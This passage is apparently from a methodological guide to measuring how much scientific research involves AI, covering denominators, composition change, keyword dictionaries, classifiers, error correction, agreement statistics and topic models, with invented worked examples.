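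Combining preprint repositories, as Qi and colleagues did in their study of two million preprints, raises a similar problem. Because medRxiv opened only in 2019, a combined series that starts earlier gains many medical papers partway through. One way to handle this is to calculate each repository's AI share before combining the shares.

### What to divide by

Dividing by all papers gives the share of papers that mention AI. Castro-Torres and colleagues object to this denominator because it includes papers that could hardly use AI as a method, such as purely theoretical work. An alternative is to divide only by papers that report some method of collecting or analysing data.

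The two denominators can give opposite results. Suppose a field publishes 1,000 papers in its first year, of which 400 report a method and 40 use AI as that method. In the second year it publishes 1,500 papers, of which 400 report a method and 48 use AI as that method. The share using AI falls from 4% to 3.2% among all papers, but rises from 10% to 12% among papers that report a method. Researchers who analyse data have turned toward AI, but the field has also published many more essays and commentaries.

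Papers that report a method are the better denominator for measuring AI as a method. They would be a poor choice for AI as a subject, because an essay on whether students should use ChatGPT may report no method. Such papers are also harder to identify. A dictionary of methods may miss interviews or archival work, and authors may be more likely to mention a neural network in the abstract than an ordinary regression. The denominator would then miss many papers without AI, and the AI share would be too high.

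Dividing the number of AI papers in a field by all papers in that field shows whether the field has shifted toward AI, whatever happens elsewhere. This works best when the field labels don't depend on AI vocabulary.

Filters change the denominator as well. *The dual impact of generative AI on research* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied 24.3 million OpenAlex publications after excluding records without references or a specified field. References are missing more often for some kinds of paper than others, so the remaining sample isn't neutral. Haupka found more references in OpenAlex after the Walden update, so the same filter might now keep a different set of papers from the same years.

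The next choice is how to express growth. If the AI share rises from 20% to 30% in computing and from 2% to 3% in all other fields, it has grown by half in both, but computing gained 10 percentage points and the other fields gained only 1. Relative growth helps compare how fast AI is spreading from different starting levels, although a small starting level can make the growth look dramatic. A rise from 0.1% to 0.4% is an increase of 300%, but only 3 more papers in every 1,000. Percentage points show how much of a field's output has changed. A study should report both measures, along with the starting level.

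### Composition change and change within fields

The AI share of all papers can rise because individual fields turn toward AI or because AI-heavy fields publish a larger part of all papers. The second kind of rise is called a composition change. Both happen at once in the following invented example.

| | Computing | All other fields | All papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of all papers, first year | 30% | 70% | 100% |
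| Part of all papers, second year | 45% | 55% | 100% |
| AI share, first year | 20% | 2% | 7.4% |
| AI share, second year | 30% | 3% | 15.15% |

To get the overall AI share, multiply each field's AI share by its part of all papers and add the results:

First year: 0.30 × 20% + 0.70 × 2% = 6% + 1.4% = 7.4%

Second year: 0.45 × 30% + 0.55 × 3% = 13.5% + 1.65% = 15.15%

The overall share rose by 7.75 points and more than doubled, even though it grew by only half in each field. To measure the change within fields, multiply the change in each field's AI share by that field's average part of all papers. Computing's average part is 37.5%, and the other fields' is 62.5%:

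0.375 × 10 + 0.625 × 1 = 3.75 + 0.625 = 4.375 points

For the composition change, multiply the change in each field's part of all papers by its average AI share. Computing gained 15 points and has an average AI share of 25%. The other fields lost 15 points and have an average AI share of 2.5%:

15 × 0.25 − 15 × 0.025 = 3.75 − 0.375 = 3.375 points

The two results add up to 7.75 points. So about 4.4 points come from change within fields and about 3.4 from composition change. For any number of fields, if *w* is a field's part of all papers and *a* is its AI share, the formula is

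change in overall share = sum of (average *w* × change in *a*) + sum of (average *a* × change in *w*).

Averaging the two years' field sizes is a convention. An analyst who keeps the fields at their first-year sizes gets 3.7 points of change within fields, and one who uses the second-year sizes gets 5.05. The 1.35-point difference arises because computing grew while its own AI share was rising, so neither change alone accounts for it. Averaging assigns half of the difference to each change.

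The result also depends on how finely the analyst divides the fields. Suppose computing consists of machine learning, where the AI share is always 80%, and other computing, where it is always 5%. If machine learning grows from a fifth to a third of computing, computing's AI share rises from 20% to 30%, as in the example. With the finer division, all of that rise is composition change. A study should therefore name the fields it used and repeat the calculation with broader or narrower ones.

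Whether composition change counts as a turn toward AI depends on the claim. If computer science makes up a larger share of all research, the overall research agenda has changed, even if no chemist or historian has taken up AI. But the claim that AI is spreading across disciplines requires evidence of change within fields. If computer scientists have only started posting more of their papers on a repository, the composition change is not evidence of a new agenda.

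### The growth of computer science on arXiv

arXiv shows how large a composition change can be. In 2021 it received 181,630 papers, of which 60,989, or 33.6%, were in computer science. By 2025 the number in computer science had grown to 136,823.

The total for 2025 has to be estimated. arXiv had received about 2 million papers by the end of 2021 and 2,980,812 by 12 March 2026, according to its *Monthly Submissions* (2026) page, so about 982,000 arrived between those dates, including 208,493 in 2023. If submissions grew at a steady rate after 2023, arXiv received roughly 285,000 papers in 2025, and about 48% of them were in computer science.

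Computer science's share of arXiv therefore rose by about 14 percentage points in four years. This shift alone adds about 1.4 points to arXiv's overall AI share for every 10 points by which the AI share in computer science exceeds that in other fields. If the AI share had stayed at 60% in computer science and 8% elsewhere (invented figures), arXiv's overall AI share would still have risen from 25.5% to 33%.

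Much of this growth continues an older trend. In the first three months of 2019, arXiv received 9,464 computer science papers, according to its *Article statistics for 2019*. It received 16,445 in the same months of 2022 and 30,906 in the same months of 2025. The count grew about 20% a year from 2019 to 2022 and about 23% a year from 2022 to 2025.

Researchers' use of AI as a working aid may partly explain the slight acceleration. arXiv says that generative AI has made papers fast and easy to write, and that submissions have risen especially sharply in computer science. If so, part of the change in the mix of papers comes from faster writing.

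## Flagging AI papers by keyword and by classifier

After choosing a collection, an analyst has to decide which of its papers are about AI. A keyword dictionary flags papers only by the listed terms they contain, while a classifier is a model that labels each paper based on its title, abstract or full text as a whole. Both mislabel some papers. If the error rates stay the same from year to year, the analyst can correct for them, but if they change, the measured AI share can rise or fall even when the research itself hasn't changed.

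### Building a dictionary

Most dictionaries start with a few seed terms that are obviously about AI, such as "machine learning". The analyst then looks for related terms, asks people to rate them, removes ambiguous ones and tests the dictionary on hand-labelled papers.

Duede and colleagues expanded their seed terms using word embeddings, which represent words as points in space so that words used in similar contexts lie close together. They trained the embeddings on AI papers from arXiv and added the ten terms nearest to each seed. AI experts at three institutions then removed terms likely to flag the wrong papers and added others. The team went through this cycle three times. They deliberately focused on current approaches to AI and left out the vocabulary of older, rule-based systems, so some of the thirteenfold growth they found since 1985 may come from the choice of words.

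Liu, Shapira and Yue (2021), in *Tracking developments in artificial intelligence research*, took their candidates from the keywords of papers that mention "artificial intelligence" or appeared in 19 specialist journals. This gave them 214 terms, of which ten became core terms. For each of the other 204 they calculated a hit ratio:

hit ratio = papers with both the candidate and a core term / all papers with the candidate

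They accepted candidates with a hit ratio of at least 70% and rejected those at 30% or below. For those in between, they read 25 abstracts that contained the candidate but no core term, and kept the candidate if more than half of the abstracts were about AI. "Random forest", a machine learning method, had a hit ratio of 46.5% and passed because 23 of its 25 abstracts were about AI. "Adaptive learning" failed because only 12 of its abstracts were.

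The hit ratio saves a lot of reading, but it measures how often a term appears alongside known AI terms, which isn't quite the same as being about AI. "Computer vision" scored 28.7%, so Liu and colleagues rejected it without reading any abstracts, though Bianchini and colleagues and Castro-Torres and colleagues both include it. A new AI term could also score too low if the people who use it no longer mention the older terms.

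Bianchini and colleagues combined lists from earlier studies into 364 candidate terms, then removed generic expressions, leaving 203. Some fairly generic terms remained. "Virtual reality" appears in 192,361 of the papers they found, and "objective function" appears in 113,739. "Objective function" is a standard term in optimisation, so a paper on delivery routes could contain it without using any AI.

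Castro-Torres et al. gave 94 terms to four colleagues with backgrounds in sociology, archaeology, law and media studies. The four rated each term as AI-related, potentially AI-related, not AI-related or unknown, and could suggest others. After a second round the list had 115 terms, and the team kept the 60 that all four had rated as AI-related. Requiring unanimity keeps out doubtful terms, but it also excludes a good term if one rater is unsure. The final list still includes the ambiguous term "fine tuning", which physicists also use when discussing the constants of nature.

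Neither list contains "ChatGPT" or "generative AI". Bianchini and colleagues' list also lacks "large language model", and Castro-Torres and colleagues' lacks "artificial intelligence", probably because they wanted a list of methods. These gaps make a large difference for the four invented abstracts from the start, which were checked against a dictionary of only four terms.

| Invented abstract | Four-term dictionary | Castro-Torres and colleagues, 60 terms | Bianchini and colleagues, 203 terms |
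|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers and homework | flagged | not flagged | not flagged |
| Chest X-rays | flagged | flagged | flagged |
| Bus fares | not flagged | not flagged | not flagged |
| Student conversations | flagged | flagged | not flagged |
| AI share | 75% | 50% | 25% |

The longest list gives the lowest share. Papers about ChatGPT often mention "artificial intelligence" somewhere, so Bianchini and colleagues would catch many of them, but the papers they miss are probably the ones that matter most for a study of generative AI. The gap also probably makes Castro-Torres and colleagues' estimate of how many papers discuss AI without using it too low. They get this estimate by comparing their keyword count with their count of papers that use AI, and a commentary on ChatGPT might not contain any of the 60 terms.

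### Words with more than one meaning

Some AI keywords have other meanings. A "transformer" can be a device that changes voltage, and an "LLM" can be a law degree. Liu and colleagues found 164 meanings for "AI", including avian influenza, active ingredient and artificial insemination, and more than 10,500 papers in which "AI" appears together with "artificial insemination". Duede and colleagues excluded "ML" because it can mean millilitre, and "convolutional" and "hyperparameter" because both have uses in mathematics and statistics unrelated to AI.

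The simplest solution is to search for a longer phrase, such as "transformer model" or "large language model". Authors usually spell out an abbreviation when they first use it, so leaving out "LLM" should lose few papers. But a search for "transformer model" would still flag papers on models of electrical transformers, so it is worth reading a sample of the flagged papers from each field.

Another solution is to count an ambiguous word only when certain other words appear nearby. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) describes trying this to find mentions of language models in scientific papers. The researchers checked whether terms such as "language model", "chatbot" or "machine translation" appeared around each possible mention. In audits, they found that the rule let in irrelevant mentions when an unrelated paper contained such a term, and missed real ones when the paper used different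 words. They did not rely on the rule for the final classification.

### Testing on hand-labelled papers

To estimate precision, someone reads a random sample of flagged papers and counts how many are about AI. *Quantifying the Benefit of Artificial Intelligence for Scientific Research* used a sample of 100. Recall is harder to estimate because it depends on how many AI papers the dictionary didn't flag. If only one unflagged paper in 100 is about AI, a reader has to go through about 1,000 to find ten.

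An easier way to estimate recall is to use papers already known to be about AI. Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham (2023), in *Identifying AI Research*, tested a dictionary developed by hand at CSET, their research centre at Georgetown University. Its 104 English terms found only 50% of some 88,000 papers from 13 leading AI conferences. This somewhat understates recall, since these conferences also accept papers on other subjects, including one that measured sales on an anonymous online marketplace. But recall was also low on arXiv, where the dictionary found 62% of the papers with AI subject labels, and 79% of the papers it flagged had such labels. One reason for the low recall is that specialists often name only an obscure technique in the abstract.

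Some analysts search with a broad list of keywords first and then check each flagged paper. *Are We Just Applying LLMs?* (2026), a study of software engineering research, found 2,009 candidates by keyword, checked them case by case, and removed 67 false positives and three records that weren't papers. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) used a language model for the second step. For the AI conference AAAI, keywords reduced 14,137 papers to 1,022, and the model reduced those to 779. This check improves precision but can't recover papers that the keywords missed.

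### Correcting the AI share for errors

If an analyst knows how often a method makes mistakes, a simple formula can correct the AI share. It needs two numbers:

- Sensitivity is the fraction of true AI papers that the method flags. It is another name for recall.
- Specificity is the fraction of non-AI papers that the method leaves unflagged.

The observed share consists of AI papers that the method found and other papers that it flagged by mistake:

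observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after the two authors who proposed it in 1978 for medical screening tests. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) explains its derivation and limits. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the same formula to language models' judgements.

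Suppose a dictionary has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.99, and the observed AI share rises from 2% to 10%. The corrected shares are

(0.02 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.01 / 0.89 = 1.1%

(0.10 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.09 / 0.89 = 10.1%.

The true share grew ninefold, not fivefold. Counting papers shows why.

| | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| All papers | 10,000 | 10,000 |
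| True AI papers | 112 | 1,011 |
| AI papers flagged | 101 | 910 |
| Other papers flagged by mistake | 99 | 90 |
| Total flagged | 200 | 1,000 |

About half of the papers flagged in the earlier year were flagged by mistake. The number of mistakes hardly changes between the two years, which makes the relative growth look much smaller than it is. Correction has much less effect on the rise in percentage points, which goes from 8 to 9.

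The estimate of specificity has to be very accurate when AI papers are rare. In this example, the true growth would be about sixfold if specificity were 0.995 and seventeenfold if it were 0.985. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), a paper on harmful posts on online platforms, likewise finds that false positives dominate the error for rare categories.

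Bianchini and colleagues corrected their keyword search by having a language model read the full texts of 121,533 papers that acknowledge using supercomputers and comparing its answers with the search results.

| | Model: AI | Model: not AI |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords: AI | 8,692 | 2,254 |
| Keywords: not AI | 5,312 | 105,275 |

If we treat the model's labels as correct, the keywords have a sensitivity of 8,692 / 14,004 = 62.1% and a specificity of 105,275 / 107,529 = 97.9%. They flag 9.0% of the papers, and the formula corrects this to 11.5%, the same share the model labeled as AI. This match is guaranteed because the error rates come from the same papers. In a field where only 1% of papers were about AI, keywords with these error rates would flag 2.7% of papers, and about three quarters of those flagged would not be about AI.

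These rates may not apply to all of science, because papers that use supercomputers are unusual. The model also makes mistakes. Bianchini and colleagues read 200 of the papers it had labelled as AI and confirmed 195, but that check doesn't show how many AI papers the model missed.

The formula can also give a negative estimate of the true share, which is impossible. With a specificity of 0.99, this happens whenever the observed share is below 1%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to a language model's judgements of whether pairs of items from peer reviews are similar, and sets negative results to zero. The model's specificity of 0.968 comes from 94 pairs, of which it got three wrong. One more mistake would have lowered the specificity to 0.957.

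Even when the correction is possible, small test samples make the corrected share uncertain. In an example from Edwards and colleagues, 5.3% of 225 pregnant women tested positive for HIV. The correction lowered this to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, largely because the estimate of specificity came from only 32 people. In the invented AI-paper example, estimating the specificity of 0.99 from 300 non-AI papers would add a margin of about ±1.3 points to the earlier year's 1.1%. With 3,000 papers, the margin would be about ±0.4 points.

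### When the vocabulary changes

Suppose that 5% of papers are about AI every year, and that a keyword dictionary never flags a paper by mistake. If it flags 60% of the AI papers in the first year and 90% in the last, only because the papers' wording has changed, the observed AI share rises by half, from 3% to 4.5%, even though the true share is constant.

Vocabulary drift can happen when authors adopt standard names for their methods, or when an analyst builds a dictionary from recent papers and uses it to search old ones. Schoeberl and colleagues warn that the terms most associated with AI in 2022 differ from those of 2012.

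An old dictionary causes the opposite problem. Liu and colleagues tested "chatbot" in early 2020, when it appeared in only 153 articles published since 2010. Of the 25 abstracts they read, 8 were relevant to AI, so they left the term out. That was sensible under their rules, but the same test might well have given a different result after ChatGPT's release. A dictionary fixed in 2020 could therefore miss a growing share of AI papers and understate the rise after 2022.

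Correcting every year with the same error rates doesn't solve the problem. If the analyst in the example used the average sensitivity of 0.75 throughout, the corrected share would rise from 4% to 6%, still a 50% increase. Using 0.6 for the first year and 0.9 for the last gives the correct share of 5% in both years.

Correcting two groups with the same error rates can make a comparison between them worse. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied cases where one language model grades the answers of two others. In a simulation where the grader was much more accurate for one model than for the other, a shared correction gave a more biased comparison than no correction. In a test on biology questions, it made the better model look worse. The same problem could arise when comparing papers from before and after ChatGPT's release if a dictionary identifies AI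 papers more accurately in one group than in the other.

An analyst should therefore label separate samples from different periods, ideally including one from just before November 2022 and one from after. Plotting the most common terms separately also helps. If nearly all the growth comes from "ChatGPT" and "large language model", the analyst can report that, and readers can see how much of the growth depends on the terms added last.

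### Classifiers that read context

A classifier can use the whole text to tell whether "transformer" means a language model or an electrical device. Some classifiers, including the one Hao and colleagues used, learn from papers that people have labelled. Others are general language models that follow written instructions.

Schoeberl and colleagues trained their classifier on arXiv papers. They counted six of arXiv's computer science categories as AI, including machine learning, computer vision and robotics, and used papers from outside them as negative examples. On held-out arXiv papers, the classifier had a precision of 89% and a recall of 87%. It also found 81% of the papers from leading AI conferences, while keywords found 50%, but many of those papers were in its training data.

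Precision would be lower in most other fields because it depends on how common AI papers are. About 16% of the arXiv test papers were AI papers, so the reported figures imply a specificity of roughly 98%. If the classifier made errors at the same rates in a field where only 2% of papers were about AI, fewer than half of the papers it flagged would be AI papers. The correction formula therefore uses specificity instead of precision.

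Different methods can produce similar totals from quite different papers. In a collection of about 72.6 million publications, Schoeberl and colleagues' keywords flagged 2.5 million and their classifier 2.7 million, but the classifier flagged only 55% of the papers that the keywords did. The team also tried a method based on existing field labels and one based on clusters of papers that cite each other. Together, the four methods flagged some 5 million papers, but only about 595,000 of these were flagged by all four.

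Castro-Torres and colleagues used a general language model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, to find papers that use AI as a method. They applied it to the abstracts of about 227 million works in two steps:

1. The model copies out the sentences that describe the study's methods.
2. It reads only those sentences, lists the methods, and answers yes or no to whether any of them is related to AI.

For the invented X-ray abstract, the first step should extract the sentence about training a neural network, and the second should return yes. For the study of teachers, the first step should extract the sentence about interviews. That sentence mentions ChatGPT, but the method is interviewing, so the second step should return no.

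Splitting the task in two makes it easier for a small model and removes many passing mentions of AI. But the instructions don't define "artificial intelligence related methods", so the model has to decide whether, say, a genetic algorithm counts. The human coders who later checked its output were told that genetic algorithms do count. Castro-Torres and colleagues also ran versions of the instructions with examples of AI and non-AI methods, to see whether the results depended on the wording.

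The classifier that Bianchini and colleagues used for their full-text check has a broader criterion. It is instructed to identify papers that develop, apply or discuss AI, so it should include the study of teachers. A study's AI share can therefore depend on a single sentence in the classifier's instructions, which is worth checking before comparing two studies.

### Agreement with human readers

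Castro-Torres and colleagues tested their method on 911 abstracts. Five people did the coding, and three of them read each abstract. The coders tried to resolve their disagreements with each other, and then the differences between their labels and the model's. The model had 83.0% precision and 96.2% recall against the labels the coders had agreed among themselves. These figures rose to 85.8% and 97.9% against the labels settled after comparison with the model. The lower figures are the fairer test, because the model's answers influenced the final labels.

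The people also found the task difficult, agreeing on 75.4% of cases when deciding whether methods were AI. The model misclassified some reviews that discuss AI without using it, as well as terms such as "artificial limb" and "autoinducer", a signalling molecule in bacteria.

Simple agreement can be misleading when most papers are not about AI, because two readers who nearly always say no will usually agree. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

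kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In Bianchini and colleagues' comparison, the keywords and the model gave the same label to 93.8% of papers. The keywords left 91% of papers unflagged and the model left 88%, so about 81.5% of the labels would have matched by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.938 − 0.815) / (1 − 0.815), or about 0.66. For Castro-Torres and colleagues' AI labels, kappa between the model and the coders was 0.81, which is good for a task this hard.

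A reported kappa is worth checking against the raw agreement rate. *Mind the Gap!* reports a kappa of 0.925 for two annotators who agreed on 111 of 120 examples. Since 111/120 is exactly 0.925, the figure appears to be simple agreement.

### Test samples that inflate recall

A random sample of abstracts would contain few AI papers, so researchers often sample roughly equal numbers from each of the classifier's categories. This is an efficient way to study the classifier's mistakes, but recall calculated directly from such a sample is usually too high.

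Suppose a test sample contains 300 papers that the classifier flagged and 600 that it didn't. Human readers find that 250 of the flagged papers and 10 of the unflagged ones are about AI. Recall in the sample is 250 / 260, or 96%. But in the full collection the classifier flags only 5% of papers, so unflagged papers make up a far larger share of it than of the sample.

| | Test sample | AI papers in sample | Collection of 100,000 | Expected AI papers |
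|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 300 | 250 | 5,000 | 4,167 |
| Not flagged | 600 | 10 | 95,000 | 1,583 |
| Recall | | 96% | | 72% |

The classifier finds 4,167 of the 5,750 AI papers in the collection, or about 72%. Precision is unaffected because the flagged papers in the sample represent those in the collection.

The sample also distorts specificity, which is 92.2% before reweighting and 99.1% after. If an analyst put the unweighted rates into the correction formula, an observed share of 5% would become a true share of about −3%. The reweighted rates give the correct share, 5.75%.

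Castro-Torres and colleagues chose their 911 abstracts in this way, aiming for about equal numbers with AI methods, other methods and no methods. They don't mention reweighting the results. If the model flagged about a third of the sample, as intended, their final precision and recall would imply roughly 261 correct flags, 43 false ones and 6 missed papers. The missed papers would be about 1% of the roughly 600 unflagged abstracts. At that rate, recall would fall from 97.9% to around 82% in a collection where the model flags 5% of papers. This estimate is rough, since three more missed papers in the sample would lower the 82% to about 75%.

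Their stated error rates also don't fit their precision and recall. For every 100 AI papers that a classifier correctly flags,

false positives = 100 × (1 / precision − 1)

missed papers = 100 × (1 / recall − 1).

A precision of 85.8% and a recall of 97.9% imply about 17 false positives and 2 missed papers for every 100 papers correctly flagged, so false positives should be nearly eight times as common as missed papers. The paper instead gives 6.7% for false negatives (missed papers) and 0.88% for false positives, which is almost the same ratio reversed. The paper probably swapped the two labels.

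The mix-up affects the paper's argument because Castro-Torres and colleagues cite the low rate of false positives as a reason to think they haven't overestimated the growth of AI. In their test sample, however, false positives were the more common mistake. The growth they found may still be right, since missed papers matter more in the full collection than in the sample, and a trend depends on how both kinds of mistake change over time.

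### What abstracts leave out

Even a perfect classifier can't find an AI method that the abstract doesn't mention. Castro-Torres and colleagues found a rate of 2.1% from abstracts and 7.6% from full texts in *PLOS ONE*, and this gap also seems to have changed over time.

| *PLOS ONE* articles with AI methods | Up to 2019 | 2020 to 2024 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| According to abstracts | 1.1% | 4.6% | 4.2 times |
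| According to full texts | 5.6% | 12.4% | 2.2 times |
| Abstract figure as a share of full-text figure | 20% | 37% | |

Abstracts and full texts both show growth, and Castro-Torres and colleagues conclude that their findings about trends hold. But relative growth is almost twice as fast in the abstracts, even though the rise in percentage points is larger in the full texts (6.8, against 3.5 in the abstracts). Castro-Torres and colleagues suggest that authors now describe AI methods in more standard ways, which makes the methods easier to recognise in an abstract. If so, this is vocabulary drift in real data, and it affects a classifier as well as a dictionary.

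The full-text figures have their own weaknesses. Castro-Torres and colleagues didn't measure how many of the full-text flags were false positives. Also, *PLOS ONE* publishes mostly empirical, quantitative research, so AI methods are probably less common elsewhere.

The gap between abstract and full-text figures also varies by field. The abstract figure is about a third of the full-text figure in the medical sciences (1.5% against 4.5%), but only about a fifth in the social sciences and humanities (2.4% against 11.2%). As a result, AI methods appear 1.6 times as common in the social sciences and humanities as in medicine when measured from abstracts, but 2.5 times as common when measured from full texts. A study that compares fields using abstracts therefore needs separate error rates for each field, as well as for each period.

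## Finding AI themes with topic models

Unlike a dictionary or a trained classifier, a topic model doesn't require the analyst to know in advance what an AI paper looks like. It can therefore find themes the analyst didn't list, such as chatbots in nursing education, and show which themes are growing outside AI. But the analyst still has to choose the number of topics, which years to model together and what to call each topic, and each choice can change the result.

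### Weighting the words

Many topic models start from a table with a row for each abstract and a column for each word. Raw counts give too much importance to words that appear everywhere, such as "results". A common remedy is TF-IDF, short for "term frequency–inverse document frequency":

weight = uses in the abstract × log(all abstracts / abstracts containing the word)

Suppose 50,000 of 100,000 abstracts contain "results" and 500 contain "chatbot". In an abstract that uses each word twice, "results" gets a weight of 2 × log 2 = 1.4 and "chatbot" gets 2 × log 200 = 10.6 (using natural logarithms). A word that appears in every abstract gets a weight of zero.

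These weights depend on the collection. If an analyst calculated them separately for each year, and "chatbot" spread from 50 to 5,000 of every 100,000 abstracts, the weight of a single use would fall from 7.6 to 3.0 even as the subject became more common. Calculating the weights once for all years avoids this.

### Splitting a table into topics

Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) approximates the table of weights, V, by multiplying two smaller tables:

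V ≈ WH

Each row of H is a topic, with a weight for every word. Each row of W gives the amount of each topic in one abstract. The algorithm looks for the W and H that minimise the squared error, the sum of (V − WH)² over all cells. Neither table may contain negative numbers, so topics can be added together to represent an abstract but not subtracted.

Here is an invented example with four abstracts and four words. The weights are whole numbers to keep the arithmetic simple.

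| Abstract | protein | folding | prompt | chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| D | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Two topics reproduce this table exactly. The protein topic has the weights (2, 1, 0, 0) and the chatbot topic has (0, 0, 1, 2). These are the amounts of each topic in each abstract:

| Abstract | Protein topic | Chatbot topic |
|---|---|---|
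| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 1 |

Abstract D, which might describe a chatbot that answers questions about protein folding, mixes both topics:

1 × (2, 1, 0, 0) + 1 × (0, 0, 1, 2) = (2, 1, 1, 2)

The algorithm usually starts with random numbers in both tables. It holds H fixed while improving W, then holds W fixed while improving H, and repeats these steps until the error stops falling, though with real abstracts the error never reaches zero.

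The result isn't directly comparable with an AI share. Half of D belongs to the chatbot topic, so that topic makes up 1.5 of the four abstracts, or 37.5%. A dictionary containing "chatbot" would flag C and D, which are 50% of the abstracts.

### Three alternatives

Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), described earlier, works with word counts and probabilities instead of weights and squared error. It assumes that each abstract's topic shares, which add up to 1, come from a Dirichlet distribution. A setting of this distribution controls how mixed the abstracts are, with low values producing abstracts that are mostly about one topic.

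LDA starts from the same expected mix of topics for every abstract, whatever its date or field. Zhou, Pan and Ke (2026) point out in *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* that this assumption conflicts with the common practice of fitting the model and then comparing groups of papers. They use a structural topic model, which extends LDA by letting the expected mix vary with these facts about the paper. The analyst has to decide how the date enters the model. A smooth curve over the years could blur a sudden jump in 2023, while a simple before-and-after variable could exaggerate one. The risk is greatest with short abstracts, which contain few words to outweigh the expected mix.

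BERTopic groups abstracts by meaning. A neural network turns each abstract into an embedding, a point in a numerical space, and a clustering algorithm finds groups of nearby points. A version of TF-IDF then picks out the words typical of each cluster. BERTopic can therefore group papers on "chatbots" with papers on "conversational agents" even if they share few words. However, standard BERTopic assigns each abstract to at most one cluster and leaves those in sparse regions without one. Abstract D could count entirely as protein research, entirely as chatbot research, or as neither. A study that uses BERTopic should report how many abstracts have no cluster and whether the denominator includes them.

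| Method | Starts from | Topics per paper | Good choice when |
|---|---|---|---|
| NMF | TF-IDF weights | Several | Abstracts are short and a simple, fast model will do |
| LDA | Word counts | Several | Texts are long enough to mix themes |
| Structural topic model | Word counts, date, field | Several | The question is how topics vary with date or field |
| BERTopic | Embeddings | Usually one | Authors use different words for the same thing |

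### How many topics?

If the analyst asks for only one topic in the example, the best fit has the weights (2, 1, 0.6, 1.2). Proteins and chatbots are then in the same topic, so the analyst couldn't track the growth of chatbot research. The squared error rises from 0 to 6.9, compared with 25 for a model with no topics. But the analyst can't choose the number of topics from the error alone, because adding topics never makes the best possible fit worse.

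Zhou and colleagues tried seven different numbers of topics between 50 and 500. They chose 150 to balance coherence (a topic's top words tend to occur together) and exclusivity (those words are rare in other topics). Their results held with 100 and 200 topics. Qi and colleagues' study of two million preprints uses 120 topics.

The right number of topics also depends on the research question. *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues, 2026) suggests that 10 to 25 topics may be enough for an overview of a field, while a narrowly defined theme may need more. Generative AI was a tiny part of most fields in early 2023, so a model with 20 topics would probably merge it into a larger topic. One test is to rerun the model with half and then double the number of topics. If the combined share of the AI topics rises by a similar amount in each model, the finding doesn't depend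 on this choice.

### Different starts, different topics

If the example lacked abstract C, the only one purely about chatbots, several pairs of topics would reproduce the other three abstracts exactly. One pair is the original protein and chatbot topics. Half of D then belongs to the chatbot topic, which makes up 17% of the collection. Another pair is the protein topic and a mixed topic with the weights (2, 1, 1, 2). All of D then belongs to the mixed topic, which makes up 33%. The random start determines which solution the algorithm finds. The same ambiguity could easily arise with a new theme, because early papers often combine it with an older subject.

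The obvious test is to run the model many times from different starting points. One way to compare two runs is to match their topics and look at the top ten words of each. If two matched topics share eight of these words, they have 12 different words between them, so their Jaccard similarity is 8 / 12 = 0.67. For methods that put each paper in one cluster, the adjusted Rand index measures how closely two runs agree on which papers belong together. It is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement.

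Published results vary on how consistent topic models are between runs. *TriTopic* (2026) reports that standard clustering methods often reach an adjusted Rand index of only about 0.72 between runs, though the paper promotes a rival method. *Exploring Topic Trends in COVID-19 Research Literature using Non-Negative Matrix Factorization* (2025) found high agreement between runs of NMF, even with more than 25 topics, and settled on 20. For LDA, *The Differential Meaning of Models* (2025) found that the random start mattered most with 5 topics and least with 200.

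Repeated runs can expose an unreliable topic, but agreement between runs doesn't prove that the topics are right. In *Repeatability is not recovery*, Magsarjav, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) generated 50 artificial collections from ten known topics, largely in the way LDA assumes, and fitted LDA to each collection 50 times. The fitted topics were generally more similar to each other than to the true ones. This was a fairly easy test for LDA, since real abstracts probably fit its assumptions less well.

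### One model for all years, or one per period?

With a single model for all years, each topic means the same thing throughout, so its yearly shares are comparable. But if the collection has grown, recent papers dominate the model, and its topics may describe older research poorly. Sampling the same number of papers from each year reduces this problem.

Fitting a separate model to each period can capture themes specific to that period. The analyst then has to match topics across models, which is hardest for the themes that matter most here. A chatbot topic from 2024 might have no counterpart in 2019, or it might resemble an older topic on dialogue systems. Merging those two topics makes the growth look gradual, while keeping them separate makes the chatbot topic look entirely new.

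A dynamic topic model is a compromise that lets each topic's vocabulary change a little from one period to the next, which suits a field whose terms are changing. But the dialogue topic could gradually take on the word "ChatGPT" without growing, so its share alone would not show a change in what researchers study. It is worth fitting both a single model and separate ones to check whether the AI topics rise at about the same time in both.

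### Naming and checking the topics

It can be hard to tell which topics are about AI. A topic whose top words are "prediction", "accuracy", "model" and "data" could be machine learning or ordinary statistics. Zhou and colleagues labelled all 150 of their topics by hand from representative words. If two people label the topics separately, their agreement shows how much the AI share depends on judgement. They should do this before seeing the trends, since a sharp rise after 2022 could tempt them to label a doubtful topic as AI.

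A word-intrusion test checks whether a topic makes sense to people. They might see "protein", "folding", "enzyme", "residue" and "chatbot" in random order and must pick the word that doesn't belong. Guessing is right 20% of the time, so a topic that scores near 20% probably has no clear theme.

Good word lists can still describe the papers badly, so the analyst should also read some papers from each AI topic. The papers with the highest topic shares are the most typical, so they are poor evidence about the rest. A random sample that includes papers with only a moderate share of the topic is more representative.

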